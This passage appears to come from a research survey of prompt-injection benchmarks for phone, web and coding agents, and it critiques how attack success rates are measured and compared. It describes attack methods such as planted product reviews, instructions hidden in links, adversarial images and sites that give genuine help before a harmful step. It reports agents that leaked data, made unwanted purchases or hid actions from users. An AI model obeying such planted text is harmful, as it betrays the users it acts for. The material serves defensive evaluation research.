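Guo and colleagues asked three people to rate 100 MIRAGE images and 100 images with AgentHazard payloads on a scale from 1 (clearly fabricated) to 5 (indistinguishable from a real screen). MIRAGE averaged 3.02, about the middle of the scale, and AgentHazard averaged 2.52. MIRAGE scored about half a point higher on each of four criteria: visual style, layout, fit of the text with the page, and how hard it was to tell that someone had altered the image.

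Yet AgentHazard's less realistic payloads succeeded more often than the other benchmark's against all five models on the three apps that both cover (Spotify, Temu and X). They succeeded 53.0% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 32.4% for the other benchmark, and 31.6% of the time with Qwen3-VL-30B, compared with 26.9%. Guo and colleagues describe this as AgentHazard trading plausibility for success.

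The comparison can't show that such a trade-off exists, because the two sets differ in their screens, goals, payloads and intents. AgentHazard's cases on these apps had only two intents, a tap and a false claim about the task's status, while MIRAGE's had all eleven. Matching the intents would probably widen the gap, since MIRAGE's two closest intents average 21.5% across the five models. The wording is a more likely explanation, because Liu and colleagues found that payloads tied to the user's task succeed far more often than bare commands.

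Guo and colleagues also used different tools to make the two sets of images. They drew AgentHazard's text with PIL, a basic programming library for editing images, and MIRAGE's with gpt-image-2, which can blend new text into a picture. They did not use AgentHazard's own drawing tool. They set up PIL to match the style of gpt-image-2, but the ratings may still partly reflect the difference between the tools.

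Realism can also trade off against attack success when it has no effect on how the agent responds. *Extended to Reality* (2026) searched for places to put text in three-dimensional scenes and found that giving more weight to physical plausibility lowered the attack success rate. Any extra requirement rules out some options, possibly including the strongest attack.

### Why a correlation near zero proves little

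In MIRAGE, an attack's success appears unrelated to how realistic its image is. Guo and colleagues had a language model rate 200 of the images for realism, then compared each rating with the share of the five models that the attack misled. The rank correlation was −0.03, which indicates almost no consistent relationship. Images that misled at least three models had the same average realism rating, 4.29, as images that misled at most one.

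This result would be important if the ratings were good, but they have several weaknesses:

- **The scores are bunched near the top.** The average was 4.28 out of 5, and 78% of images got full marks for layout. The Curator had already removed the worst images, so the test compares good imitations with slightly better ones.
- **The model was a lenient judge.** On 14 MIRAGE images that people had also rated, it gave an average of 4.57 and they gave 3.29. It also gave a perfect 5 to 13 of 19 very short payloads meant to make the agent follow a user.
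- **People hardly agreed either.** Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.15 overall and 0.01 for whether the text suited the page.

Weak agreement matters less for the comparison with AgentHazard, because random disagreements largely cancel out over 100 images. They don't cancel out in the same way in a correlation, which depends on each image's score.

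The study could have missed a moderate effect of realism because the model's ratings were noisy. Suppose that realism as people see it has a correlation of 0.3 with success. The model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with people's, so their correlation with success would be roughly 0.3 × 0.29, or 0.09. With 200 images, a measured correlation of −0.03 is compatible with anything from about −0.17 to 0.11, which includes 0.09.

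Differences in intent also make the effect of realism harder to isolate. Payloads that tried to make the agent follow a user had the highest average realism, 4.66, but succeeded only 17% of the time, for reasons that may be unrelated to appearance. Comparing images with the same intent would be a fairer test.

Guo and colleagues conclude that filtering out poor-looking screens can't reliably stop these attacks. The correlation is weak support for this, because a filter that caught every altered screen would work whether or not realism predicted success. A direct test is better evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B judged whether each screenshot was authentic, and it flagged 58.7% of the attacked screens but also 36.5% of the clean ones. On Spotify it flagged 70% of clean screens, which would make an agent with this filter almost unusable. The test used one small model with one prompt, so a better detector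 might still work.

### How many taps would happen anyway?

In MIRAGE, Guo and colleagues did not test the models on the original screenshots with the same goals, so nobody knows how often a model would have taken the attacker's action without the payload.

An agent could quite often make the tap an attacker wants even if the payload has no effect on it. Suppose a shopping page shows three reviews, one of which the attacker has altered, and the user asks the agent to open one about the product's quality. If all three are reasonable choices and the agent picks one at random, it will tap the altered review a third of the time. Each of those taps counts as a successful attack.

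This is an inference from the design, not a measured result. The rule requires at least three plausible regions, and there may be more, because it also requires every region the Localizer marked to be plausible. The typical screen had five such regions after the checks. With k equally attractive regions, the chance of tapping the target is 1/k:

| Plausible regions | Chance of tapping the target without an attack |
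|---|---|
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 17% |

The five tap intents had average success rates of 14%, 17%, 17%, 20% and 40%, with the external link the highest. The other four were no higher than the 20% expected from choosing at random among five regions, so some of these payloads may have had no effect or even made the agent less likely to tap the target.

Real agents don't choose evenly among reviews. One review may fit the goal better than the others, and replacing its text may make it a better or worse match. The true baseline could therefore be well above or below these figures.

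Guo and colleagues introduced the ambiguity rule so that a failure would reflect the injection and not trouble reading the screen. They accept that the rule doesn't fully replace a clean run. For taps, the rule may even make failures harder to attribute to the injection, because it makes the attacker's target a reasonable answer to the user's request.

The other intents are much less affected. Every goal requires tapping something, so an agent on a clean screen would have little reason to wait, go back or end the task. The 72% rate for waiting is therefore strong evidence that planted text can control these models. Even if every successful tap would have happened without the planted text, the remaining successes would be about 17% of all cases, compared with the published average of 27%.

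### Size and contrast matter if the agent can't read the text

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (*EVA*, 2025) varied a pop-up's appearance while keeping its wording fixed. They showed it to two models in three sizes, three positions and two text colours, on 100 tasks. The attack success rate stayed between 13.3% and 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and between 28.3% and 40.0% for GPT-4V. In one comparison, changing the text from black to red lowered Qwen2.5-VL's rate from 19.4% to 14.4%.

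When Lu and colleagues kept the appearance fixed and changed the wording, the average rate rose from 16.2% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 23.6% to 61.4% for GPT-4V. They conclude that wording matters and appearance hardly does once the pop-up is visible. But they developed the new wording by learning from the agents' responses, and tried only a fixed grid of appearances. A similar search for the best appearance might also have found an effect. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a review should match its page, because a pop-up remains a pop-up even when it is in the wrong place.

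Attacks planted in images tend to succeed more often when the text is easier to see. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested identically worded attacks in documents that a model read as images. Enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels raised attack success by more than 25 percentage points, and so did increasing the image's width from 704 to 1,280 pixels. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 succeeded 47% of the time with text large enough to fill a line, but only 7% and 5% of the time, respectively, with 8-pixel text. When the text almost matched the background, neither model obeyed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less sensitive to text size.

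These experiments are about legibility, which is different from realism. A huge banner is legible even though it looks unrealistic, and a model may struggle to read the small print under a genuine photo. A benchmark that shows a review in larger letters than the real app uses could overstate the risk, even if the review is otherwise convincing.

Whether the model receives words as text or as an image also matters. In *Render Before Reading*, converting an agent's tool results into images cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 29.2% to 7.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 50.8% to 12.3% for Kimi K2.6. In AgentHazard, by contrast, screenshots misled agents more than structured text did. But the settings are very different. A phone agent has to act on what it sees in the screenshot, while the agents in *Render Before Reading* received their instructions as text and only outside content as images.

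### Text that fits the user's task

There is stronger evidence that fit matters. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a set of end-to-end tests in a simulated online shop. The attacker can write product reviews and choose their star ratings, but can't change the site or the agent. The benchmark's 264 cases combine 22 attack templates with 12 product categories. The payload is in a review in 156 cases and, for comparison, in the user's own request in the rest.

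The researchers tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every case three times. The success rate of attacks through reviews ranged from 41.67% against NanoBrowser with GPT-5 to 68.59% against NanoBrowser with Gemini.

One experiment varied how closely the attacker's aim matched the user's. The user wanted to buy a certain product, and the planted review pushed the agent towards something else:

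| What the review pushed for | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Another product in the same category | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| A product in a different category | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Something other than a purchase | 5.6% | 27.8% |

The top two rows are the best comparison because the attacker wants a purchase in both. Switching to an unrelated product cut the success rate by 40 to 51 points. The last row also changes the action, so it mixes the effect of fit with the effect of intent, which was large in MIRAGE.

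Attacks that failed could still disrupt the user's task. NanoBrowser failed to do what the user wanted in 48.6% of runs when the review called for something other than a purchase, compared with 8.3% when the review suggested a similar product. A shopper might notice a failed order sooner than a completed order for a slightly different phone case.

A second experiment tested whether agents check a review against its rating. The review gave reasons to cancel a purchase, with either a matching low rating or a contradictory high one. With GPT-5, the contradiction reduced the attack success rate from 55.6% to 19.4%. With Gemini, the rate was 86.1% in both cases. Some models evidently use the surrounding cues, but this won't protect users for long, because an attacker who writes a review also chooses its rating and can make the two match.

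Studies of other kinds of agent also suggest that planted text works better when it fits the task. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) inserted false steps into a web agent's plan, which someone posting a review could not do. On tasks that asked for an opinion, steps that fitted the task succeeded 94.7% of the time and unrelated steps 70.7%. On factual tasks, the rates were 18.7% and 0%.

### When a planted review is just bad advice

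StakeBench's success rate may be high partly because users in the purchase tests let the agent buy a different product if the reviews recommended one. An agent that follows a dishonest recommendation in these tests uses its discretion badly, but it doesn't disobey anyone. Under METAPI's owner-authority rule, a dishonest recommendation alone would not count as an injection.

The rates for individual templates fit this reading. With GPT-5, NanoBrowser bought the attacker's preferred product in 88.9% of runs after a misleading comparison, and it gave a biased recommendation in 100%. It never published the user's personal details or placed the three separate orders called for in another review. With Gemini, however, it published personal details in 44.4% of runs and placed the three orders in 75.0%.

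Changing the user's request also changed how often the attack succeeded. In one purchase test that kept the planted review the same, the success rate fell from 77.8% to 66.0% when the request left out permission to pay with saved details, and to 61.1% when it left out a remark that the user was in a hurry.

Wang and colleagues ran some tasks without an attack, and found that the agents failed the user's task 16 to 27 points more often when a payload was present. They don't report how often the agents did what the attacker wanted on the runs without an attack. That baseline hardly matters when the attacker wants someone's address published, which an agent would almost never do unprompted. It matters more when the attacker wants a biased recommendation, because the agent might have praised the same product anyway.

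### Genuine help before the harmful step

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, include the baseline that MIRAGE lacks. They gave three coding agents 56 office tasks and let them look for guidance on websites, some of which an attacker controlled. The task, harmful action and site design stayed the same, and only the page with the instruction changed. When that page was harmless, no agent took the harmful action.

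Fixed templates modelled on InjecAgent and AgentDojo succeeded in 19.6% and 21.4% of scenarios, and text adapted to the page succeeded in 32.1%. This gain was much smaller than in StakeBench, and most of it came from one agent, QwenCode, where adapted text succeeded in 48.2% of scenarios and the better template in 30.4%. For the other two agents, adapted text succeeded in only two and four more scenarios out of 56 than the better template did.

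A far more effective approach was for the attacker's site to give the agent five pieces of correct, useful help and then present the harmful action as the next step. Against Codex with GPT-5.5, this succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios, compared with 25.0% when the site gave no help first. Against ZCode, the rate rose from 37.5% to 67.9%. Agents may therefore be more likely to follow an instruction that comes after genuine content than one that only resembles it.

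The experiment also provides weak evidence that looks can matter. Removing the site's logos and official-sounding language reduced the attack's success rate against Codex from 85.7% to 29.0%. Because Xu and colleagues removed both together, we can't tell how much the logos contributed. Few reviewers could use either technique, since they don't control the shop's branding and can usually post only one short review per product.

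Pictures can mislead agents too. In a small experiment, StakeBench added false bestseller badges to a seller's photo of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi and left the page's text unchanged. The agent then chose that pack in 76.7% of runs, up from 10%. With a low rating next to it, the agent chose it in 23.3% of runs, but there were no runs with ratings and the original photo for comparison. The badges added a false claim, so this experiment too tests what the content says more than how well it blends in.

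### The same screen with six different reviews

Settling the question would take a paired experiment, in which each agent sees the same screen with the same goal several times and only the planted text changes. For the battery-life page, six versions would be enough:

| Review on the page | Asks for the attacker's action | Style | Suits the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | App's own | Yes |
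| Neutral replacement of the same length | No | App's own | Yes |
| Relevant payload | Yes | App's own | Yes |
| Relevant payload | Yes | Pasted on | Yes |
| Irrelevant payload | Yes | App's own | No |
| Irrelevant payload | Yes | Pasted on | No |

All four payloads would contain instructions for the same action, placed in the same spot, in letters of equal size and contrast. The same tool would draw all the replacement text, so that editing traces could not explain any difference in results. Several people would confirm beforehand that the pasted-on versions look worse and that the irrelevant ones don't fit.

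The effect of a payload is then the extra share of runs in which the agent takes the attacker's action:

effect = P(action, given the payload) − P(action, given the neutral text)

If an agent taps the altered review in 25% of runs with the payload and 20% with neutral text, the attack accounts for only five of those 25 percentage points. Testing the agent on the original review as well shows whether editing the screen changes its behaviour by itself. *Extended to Reality* used similar controls (planted text, neutral text of the same length and no text), but only to check whether the planted words influenced a model that rated plausibility.

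The experiment would need more cases than most of those above. If changing planted text from a pasted-on style to the app's own style altered the outcome on a fifth of screens, reliably detecting a five-point difference in success rate would take about 600 pairs by the usual statistical standards. With MIRAGE's 353 combinations of screen and goal, the smallest detectable difference would be about seven points, or somewhat more because many combinations share a screenshot.

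The results would also need to be reported separately for each intent, since a strong effect on waiting could hide the lack of one on taps. For taps, the goal should name a single review, so that tapping any other is clearly a mistake. If the pasted-on and native versions then worked equally well, benchmark makers could draw their payloads with a simple tool and focus on the wording.

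## How the test setting and the counting rules change the reported success rate

Two research teams could test the same agent with the same hostile review on the same product page and still publish different attack success rates. One team might score the agent's first tap, while the other checks the shopping basket at the end. If the agent never reaches the review, the run might be excluded by one team and counted as a failed attack by the other.

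### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) scored every run in two ways. It tested web agents on working copies of the code-sharing site GitLab and a forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker could write issues, posts and comments but could not change the layout or anyone else's text. The benchmark paired 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the user's account, with simple user requests, such as upvoting a post. With two user requests per site and two styles of payload, this made 84 cases.

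GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had started to follow the attacker. A program then checked the site to see whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. These are the results for agents without an added warning about planted instructions:

| Agent's model | Started to follow the attacker | Achieved the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
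| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with browser tools | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, with page text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |

The o1 agent started to follow the attacker's instructions in 72 of the 84 cases but completed the attacker's goal in only 14. Most of the goals take several steps. To change an email address, for example, the agent has to open the account settings, enter the new address and save it. Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one of the user requests. In nearly half of those cases, its first action after reading the payload served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, and it often got confused and clicked on things that served neither the user nor the attacker.

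WASP describes the agents' low completion rates on the attacker's tasks as "security through incompetence". The same agents completed between 2% and 21% of a harder set of ordinary tasks on the two sites, with no attack present. The o1 agent did best on those ordinary tasks and also completed the attacker's tasks most often. Models that are much better at long tasks have since replaced all of these, so WASP's low completion rates are no longer reassuring.

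Whether a benchmark counts diversions or achieved goals can even change which attack looks stronger. WASP stated the attacker's instruction openly in half of its payloads and hid it in a link's URL in the other half. The link version diverted Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 81.0% of cases but never achieved the attacker's goal. The open version diverted it in only 26.2% of cases but achieved the goal in 7.1% (3 of 42). Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which worked from screenshots, couldn't always see the whole URL. If so, it would have followed the link without learning what to do next.

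The share of runs in which the agent starts to obey planted instructions shows whether they can take control of a model, which matters most to the people who train it. The share in which it finishes carrying them out shows how much damage a particular agent would have done in that test. Both figures need to be read with the last column of the table. GPT-4o-mini's 0.0% may reflect poor ability rather than security, because that agent also failed most of the easy tasks its user had set.

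### 142 attacks in working phone apps

The phone benchmark *MobileWorldSafety* combines both kinds of outcome in one rate. Its 142 tasks run on emulated phones in 13 Android apps, including email, text messaging, calendar, maps and shopping apps. Each task has a harmless user goal, a payload, content that carries it and a test for whether the harm occurred. The harms include leaked documents, unwanted purchases, deleted data and false statements sent in the user's name.

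The researchers load the payload into the app's own data before the run starts, and the app then displays it like any other content. (AgentHazard, by contrast, draws its text over the screen.) They use five kinds of carrier:

| Carrier | Examples | How the payload gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | Emails, text messages | Already in the inbox |
| Web content | Web pages, product pages | Stored in local copies of the pages |
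| Community content | Social posts, team chat messages | Posted on local copies of the services |
| Stored records | Invoices, PDFs, calendar events | Saved on the phone, as if from an attachment, download or invitation |
| Tool responses | Search or location data from an outside service | Inserted into the service's reply |

An ordinary person could supply most of this content, but supplying tool responses would usually require control of the outside service. Tool responses were also the least effective carrier against all six agents tested.

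The researchers simplified some of the hardest tasks so that agents would reach the payload more often. In one task, the agent originally had to find information in a browser and copy it into an email, but in the simpler version it had to reply to an email already in the inbox. This change makes the test a better measure of how agents respond to payloads but a worse measure of how often they would encounter one during long tasks.

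When a run ends, a program checks the final state of the phone, for example to see whether an email went to the attacker's address. If the harm occurred, the run counts as a successful attack even if the agent also did what the user wanted. If the harm did not occur and the user's task is also unfinished, a language model reads the logs and screenshots and decides what happened. Every run gets one of five labels:

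| Label | What happened to the attack | User's task | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | The harm occurred | Finished or not | Program |
| Defended | The harm did not occur | Finished | Program |
| Partial | The agent took at least one step towards the harm | Not finished | Model judge |
| Stalled | The agent saw the payload but took no such step | Not finished | Model judge |
| Run failed | The agent never saw the payload | Not finished | Model judge |

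The attack success rate is then:

ASR = (Executed + Partial) / (142 − Run failed)

By this formula, the six agents scored between 40.4% and 66.9%.

Similar mistakes can receive different labels. Suppose an agent drafts an email to the attacker, then deletes it. If the agent goes on to finish the user's task, the program labels the run Defended. If it fails the task for an unrelated reason, the judge should label the run Partial, and the run would then count as a successful attack.

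### The same runs, counted four ways

*MobileWorldSafety* publishes the number of runs with each label, so it is possible to recalculate the rates under other rules. The first column of percentages below is the published ASR:

| Agent | Runs that never reached the payload | Executed or Partial, of runs that reached it | Executed or Partial, of all 142 | Executed only, of runs that reached it | Executed only, of all 142 |
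|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 12 | 66.9% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 18 | 51.6% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24 | 49.2% | 40.8% | 39.0% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 47.5% | 40.1% | 33.3% | 28.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 44.3% | 33.1% | 36.8% | 27.5% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 40.4% | 25.4% | 32.6% | 20.4% |

The attack success rate for MAI-UI-8B, a small model trained to operate screens, changes the most when failed runs are included. The agent never saw the payload in 53 of its 142 runs. The published rate of 40.4% excludes those runs and measures how often the agent starts to obey a payload once it has seen one. Including them gives 25.4%, which measures how often an attack in this set influences the agent as it is now, counting the times it gets lost. Someone deciding whether to use this agent today might prefer the 25.4% figure. But a better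 version would get lost less often, and that figure doesn't indicate how vulnerable it might then be.

The 53 runs in which MAI-UI-8B didn't reach the payload also leave its rate very uncertain. If it had reached every payload, its rate could have been anywhere from 25.4% (resisting all 53) to 62.7% (obeying all 53). The same range for Gemini-3-Pro is 61.3% to 69.7%.

Leaving out failed runs also means that each agent is scored on a different set of tasks. Gemini-3-Pro's score covers 130 tasks and MAI-UI-8B's only 89, which are probably easier on average. The formula has already removed the runs that failed to reach the payload, so those failures can't directly explain the lower rates of the two specialised agents, although *MobileWorldSafety* largely attributes the lower rates to them. The failures could still matter indirectly if the payloads in easy tasks were less persuasive. Comparing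 the agents only on tasks where all of them saw the payload would show whether this is the case.

If only Executed runs count, the success rate measures how often attackers achieved their goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate falls the most, from 47.5% to 33.3%, because 17 of the 57 attacks counted in the published rate were only partial. This change moves it from more vulnerable than GUI-Owl to slightly less vulnerable, but with just over 100 runs for each agent, neither difference is large enough to rank them reliably.

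### Does reasoning make an agent more vulnerable?

The researchers also ran Gemini-3-Flash with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it acts. They concluded that reasoning raises the attack success rate:

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | 57 | 58 |
| Partial | 16 | 4 |
| Defended | 48 | 47 |
| Stalled | 5 | 12 |
| Run failed | 16 | 21 |
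| Published ASR | 57.9% | 51.2% |
| Executed only, of runs that reached the payload | 45.2% | 47.9% |

If only completed attacks count, the result reverses. The number of completed attacks is almost identical, at 57 and 58, and the rates differ mainly because more runs reached the payload with reasoning switched on. The published effect comes entirely from runs labelled Partial. *MobileWorldSafety* suggests that reasoning leads the agent to carry on when it would otherwise have given up, so that Stalled runs become Partial ones. This is possible, and it would matter to a developer worried about half-finished attacks, but it doesn't show that attackers achieve their goals more often against a model that reasons.

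The published difference of about seven points could also be due to chance, which can easily produce a gap of that size with roughly 125 runs on each side. The researchers ran each test only once because of the cost, and they report no margins of error.

The Partial label also calls for caution because it depends on a model judge. An expert independently labelled the 76 unclear runs from Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and agreed with the judge on 70. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had seen the payload, which affects how many runs are counted. The final rates hardly change with the expert's labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stays at 47.5% and Gemini-3-Pro rises from 66.9% to 68.0%. The researchers did not repeat this check for Gemini-3-Flash.

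### Where the prevented attacks went

The five labels are most useful for judging a defence. An instruction to treat content in apps as untrusted lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5 from 51.6% to 37.0%. Successful attacks fell by 17, but runs that safely finished the user's task rose by only two, while stalled runs rose from 2 to 20. The warning mostly turned attacks into unfinished tasks, which is an improvement if the attack would have leaked a contract, but still leaves the user without what they asked for.

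A more elaborate defence added a scanner for planted instructions and a check before each risky action. It lowered the rate only slightly further, to 35.7%, and caused 24 runs to stall.

Agents fail some tasks even without an attack. Qwen3.5 finished 58 of the 142 tasks under attack and 89 in clean runs, so it would have failed 53 of them anyway. According to *MobileWorldSafety*, most of the runs that attackers hijacked were on tasks the agent could not do even without an attack. The researchers suggest that an agent struggling with its real task may follow a clear planted instruction because it offers a way forward. In WASP, weak agents often failed to finish the attacker's task, while in *MobileWorldSafety* weakness may have made the agent easier to hijack. Both can be true, since many of the instructions planted in *MobileWorldSafety* were simpler than the user's request.

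### Pages that change between visits

A real shopping page usually changes from one visit to the next. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two consecutive searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, which showed the same product photo in different places with different products around it. An attacker who uploads a photo can't control where it appears or which products surround it.

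The payload in this study is a photo with slightly altered pixels. The attacker uses a copy of the agent's model to find changes that make the agent open a certain web address. Earlier researchers developed such images on pages that varied little or not at all, and reported fairly high success rates. Zhang and colleagues retested two of these methods on generated pages imitating six shopping, social media and music sites, with 1,200 test cases per site. The image's position and surroundings varied from case to case. The team also tested its own method, Chameleon, which develops the image on many varied pages.

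| Model | Image developed with no page around it | Image developed on 12 handmade screens | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

A benchmark that always shows an image in the same place can exaggerate the danger of an attack that works only there. It can also miss the danger of an attack like Chameleon, whose advantage appears only when the page changes.

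The size of the exaggeration is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues did not run the older attacks on fixed pages with the same models. Chameleon also had an advantage in the comparison, because the same program generated its training pages and the test pages, although with different content. The results may not apply to a written review. A readable instruction doesn't depend on exact pixels, so moving it down the page should matter less if the agent still sees it.

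The scoring, by contrast, lowers the reported success rate. An attack counts as a success only if the agent's reply exactly matches the attacker's target action. An extra space, a "www" in front of the address or a few more characters after it makes the attempt a failure, even if the browser would have opened the attacker's site. Zhang and colleagues accept that their rates are a lower bound. They don't report the number of near misses, so readers can't tell how far the reported rates fall below the true ones.

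These tests also use a single screen each, with a random list of earlier actions as the agent's history. In one end-to-end trial on a copy of a music site, the agent opened the attacker's page instead of the playlist its user had asked for. This confirms that the attack can work in a running browser, but one trial isn't enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

### The right tool for the wrong reason

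Loose matching causes the opposite error. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a phone case, and a planted review contains an instruction to buy a different one. If the evaluator counts every use of "Add to Cart" as a successful attack, it will count one even when the agent ignores the review and buys the right case.

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, found that an existing benchmark counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever it used the tool for. Agents in the benchmark read email and files and query databases. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking the details of each action, such as the address an email went to, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. In 53 of the 56 runs that the old rule counted as successful attacks, the agent had not done what the attacker wanted.

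The ratio of false alarms to real successes is high partly because real successes were rare. When an agent almost always resists, even a modest number of false alarms will outnumber the real successes. METAPI's rule is less crude because it checks the details of the action, but it can still count a harmful request as a success when a defence later blocks it.

A worse problem with the same benchmark was that 39 of its 43 payloads never reached the agent. The program inserted a payload only if a description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it continued without an error message and still counted the run as an attack. One model had an ASR of 62.8% in the original benchmark, but in Shaw's corrected version it read the payload in 41 of 43 cases and never obeyed it.

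Undelivered payloads would normally make an agent look safer than it is. Here the loose scoring more than offset that effect, and the resulting number was believable. A third fault was that the benchmark counted ordinary errors, such as missing files, as tasks the defences had wrongly blocked. The evidence for this was that it recorded many wrongly blocked tasks even for agents with no defence.

Shaw's corrected program does not start if a payload's location doesn't exist, if the user's task gives the agent no reason to open that location, or if the scoring could never count the attacker's goal as achieved. It also saves every action so that others can rescore the runs. Neither feature requires a more realistic benchmark, and an elaborate copy of a shopping app would need the same checks.

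### When a language model keeps score

Fixed rules can't recognise every way of obeying an attacker, so many benchmarks use a language model as a judge. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a program. It tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer, with instructions planted in files, program output and similar places. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had influenced the agent's behaviour, and the program checked for concrete evidence, such as a changed file. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the program.

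Three people then labelled a sample of 219 runs without seeing the judge's answers. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they said the agent complied, and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 151 runs that could be compared. These error rates are probably higher than in the full set, because the researchers deliberately included many runs on which different judges disagreed. A majority vote of three models from different companies matched the human labels much better.

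The two kinds of error partly cancel out in an average, but they still distort comparisons. If a judge misses a share m of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the other runs, then:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f

With the error rates from the human sample, m is 0.40 and f is about 0.09:

| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 34% |

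Such a judge would be almost exactly right about a typical model, but it would make the safest model look twice as bad as it is and hide much of the worst model's weakness. This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every model, which may not be true.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the judge and the program gave different results on 10.8% of runs. In about three-quarters of these, only the judge counted the attack as successful, often because the agent had begun to cooperate without leaving the expected evidence. In the rest, only the program did, typically because the agent had done something for the user that happened to resemble the attack. The choice of scorer can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4 was less vulnerable than the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo when the judge scored the runs (12.6% against 16.8%), but more vulnerable when the program did (19.6% against 7.5%).

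Partial success is especially hard to agree on. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports results from two scoring methods on the same 14,560 runs of one agent system. The full success rates were almost the same, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but the partial compliance rates were 2.0% and 7.3%, which brought the combined rates to 7.6% and 12.6%. When a benchmark includes partial successes in its headline figure, as MobileWorldSafety does, that figure depends heavily on what its judge counts as partial success.

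### Three faults behind a plausible number

Measurement faults are easier to find when the result looks wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) describes three such faults found during a study of detectors, the programs that scan text for planted instructions before an agent reads it. When a detector missed an attack, the study measured its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the text was harmless.

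Biswas first tested the detectors on planted instructions alone, without the email or document that would normally surround them. The confidence score was near 0.99, but the test was invalid because attacks don't arrive in that form. Biswas then put the instructions into documents and trained a new detector on a different collection of attacks. It flagged nearly every document, hostile or not, because it had learned to recognise unfamiliar subject matter instead of planted instructions.

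The third attempt used published detectors, and the score was again near 0.99. This time the problem was in the attack collection. Many of its "attacks" were harmless requests, such as one to recommend a book, which a detector should arguably let through. Biswas removed them and repeated the test, and the score for the genuine attacks was still between 0.99 and 1.00.

The faulty tests and the corrected one gave nearly the same answer, so a plausible number was not evidence that the method worked. The confidence score for missed attacks was also limited to a narrow range. A detector misses an attack when its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold, and the thresholds in this study were between 0.004 and 0.028, so the score could not be lower than 0.972. Biswas points this out and adds that most missed attacks had danger estimates well below the thresholds, which supports the conclusion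 better than the headline figure does.

Tests of whole agents can also count harmless requests as attacks, and METAPI's owner-authority rule is one way to avoid this.

### Before comparing two success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. It makes no sense to compare the share of patients who survive three years on one drug with the share who survive two years on another, however many patients took part. Their main examples involve users trying to get forbidden answers from a model, but the argument applies equally to planted text.

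Reported success rates often differ because researchers count attempts differently. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 64% for 20 attempts. For the same attack on the same agent, one researcher could therefore report 64% by taking the best of 20 attempts, while another could report 5% by averaging them.

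The definition of a successful attack can also include conditions unrelated to the harm. In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models, and would presumably have been higher without the concealment requirement.

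Researchers sometimes test defences only on cases where the attack tends to work, which is sensible but makes the results easy to misread. In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues tested a written warning to the agent on a difficult subset, where it reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, preventing about three-quarters of the successful attacks. Comparing 14.3% with the benchmark's overall average of 19.6% would make the gain look small.

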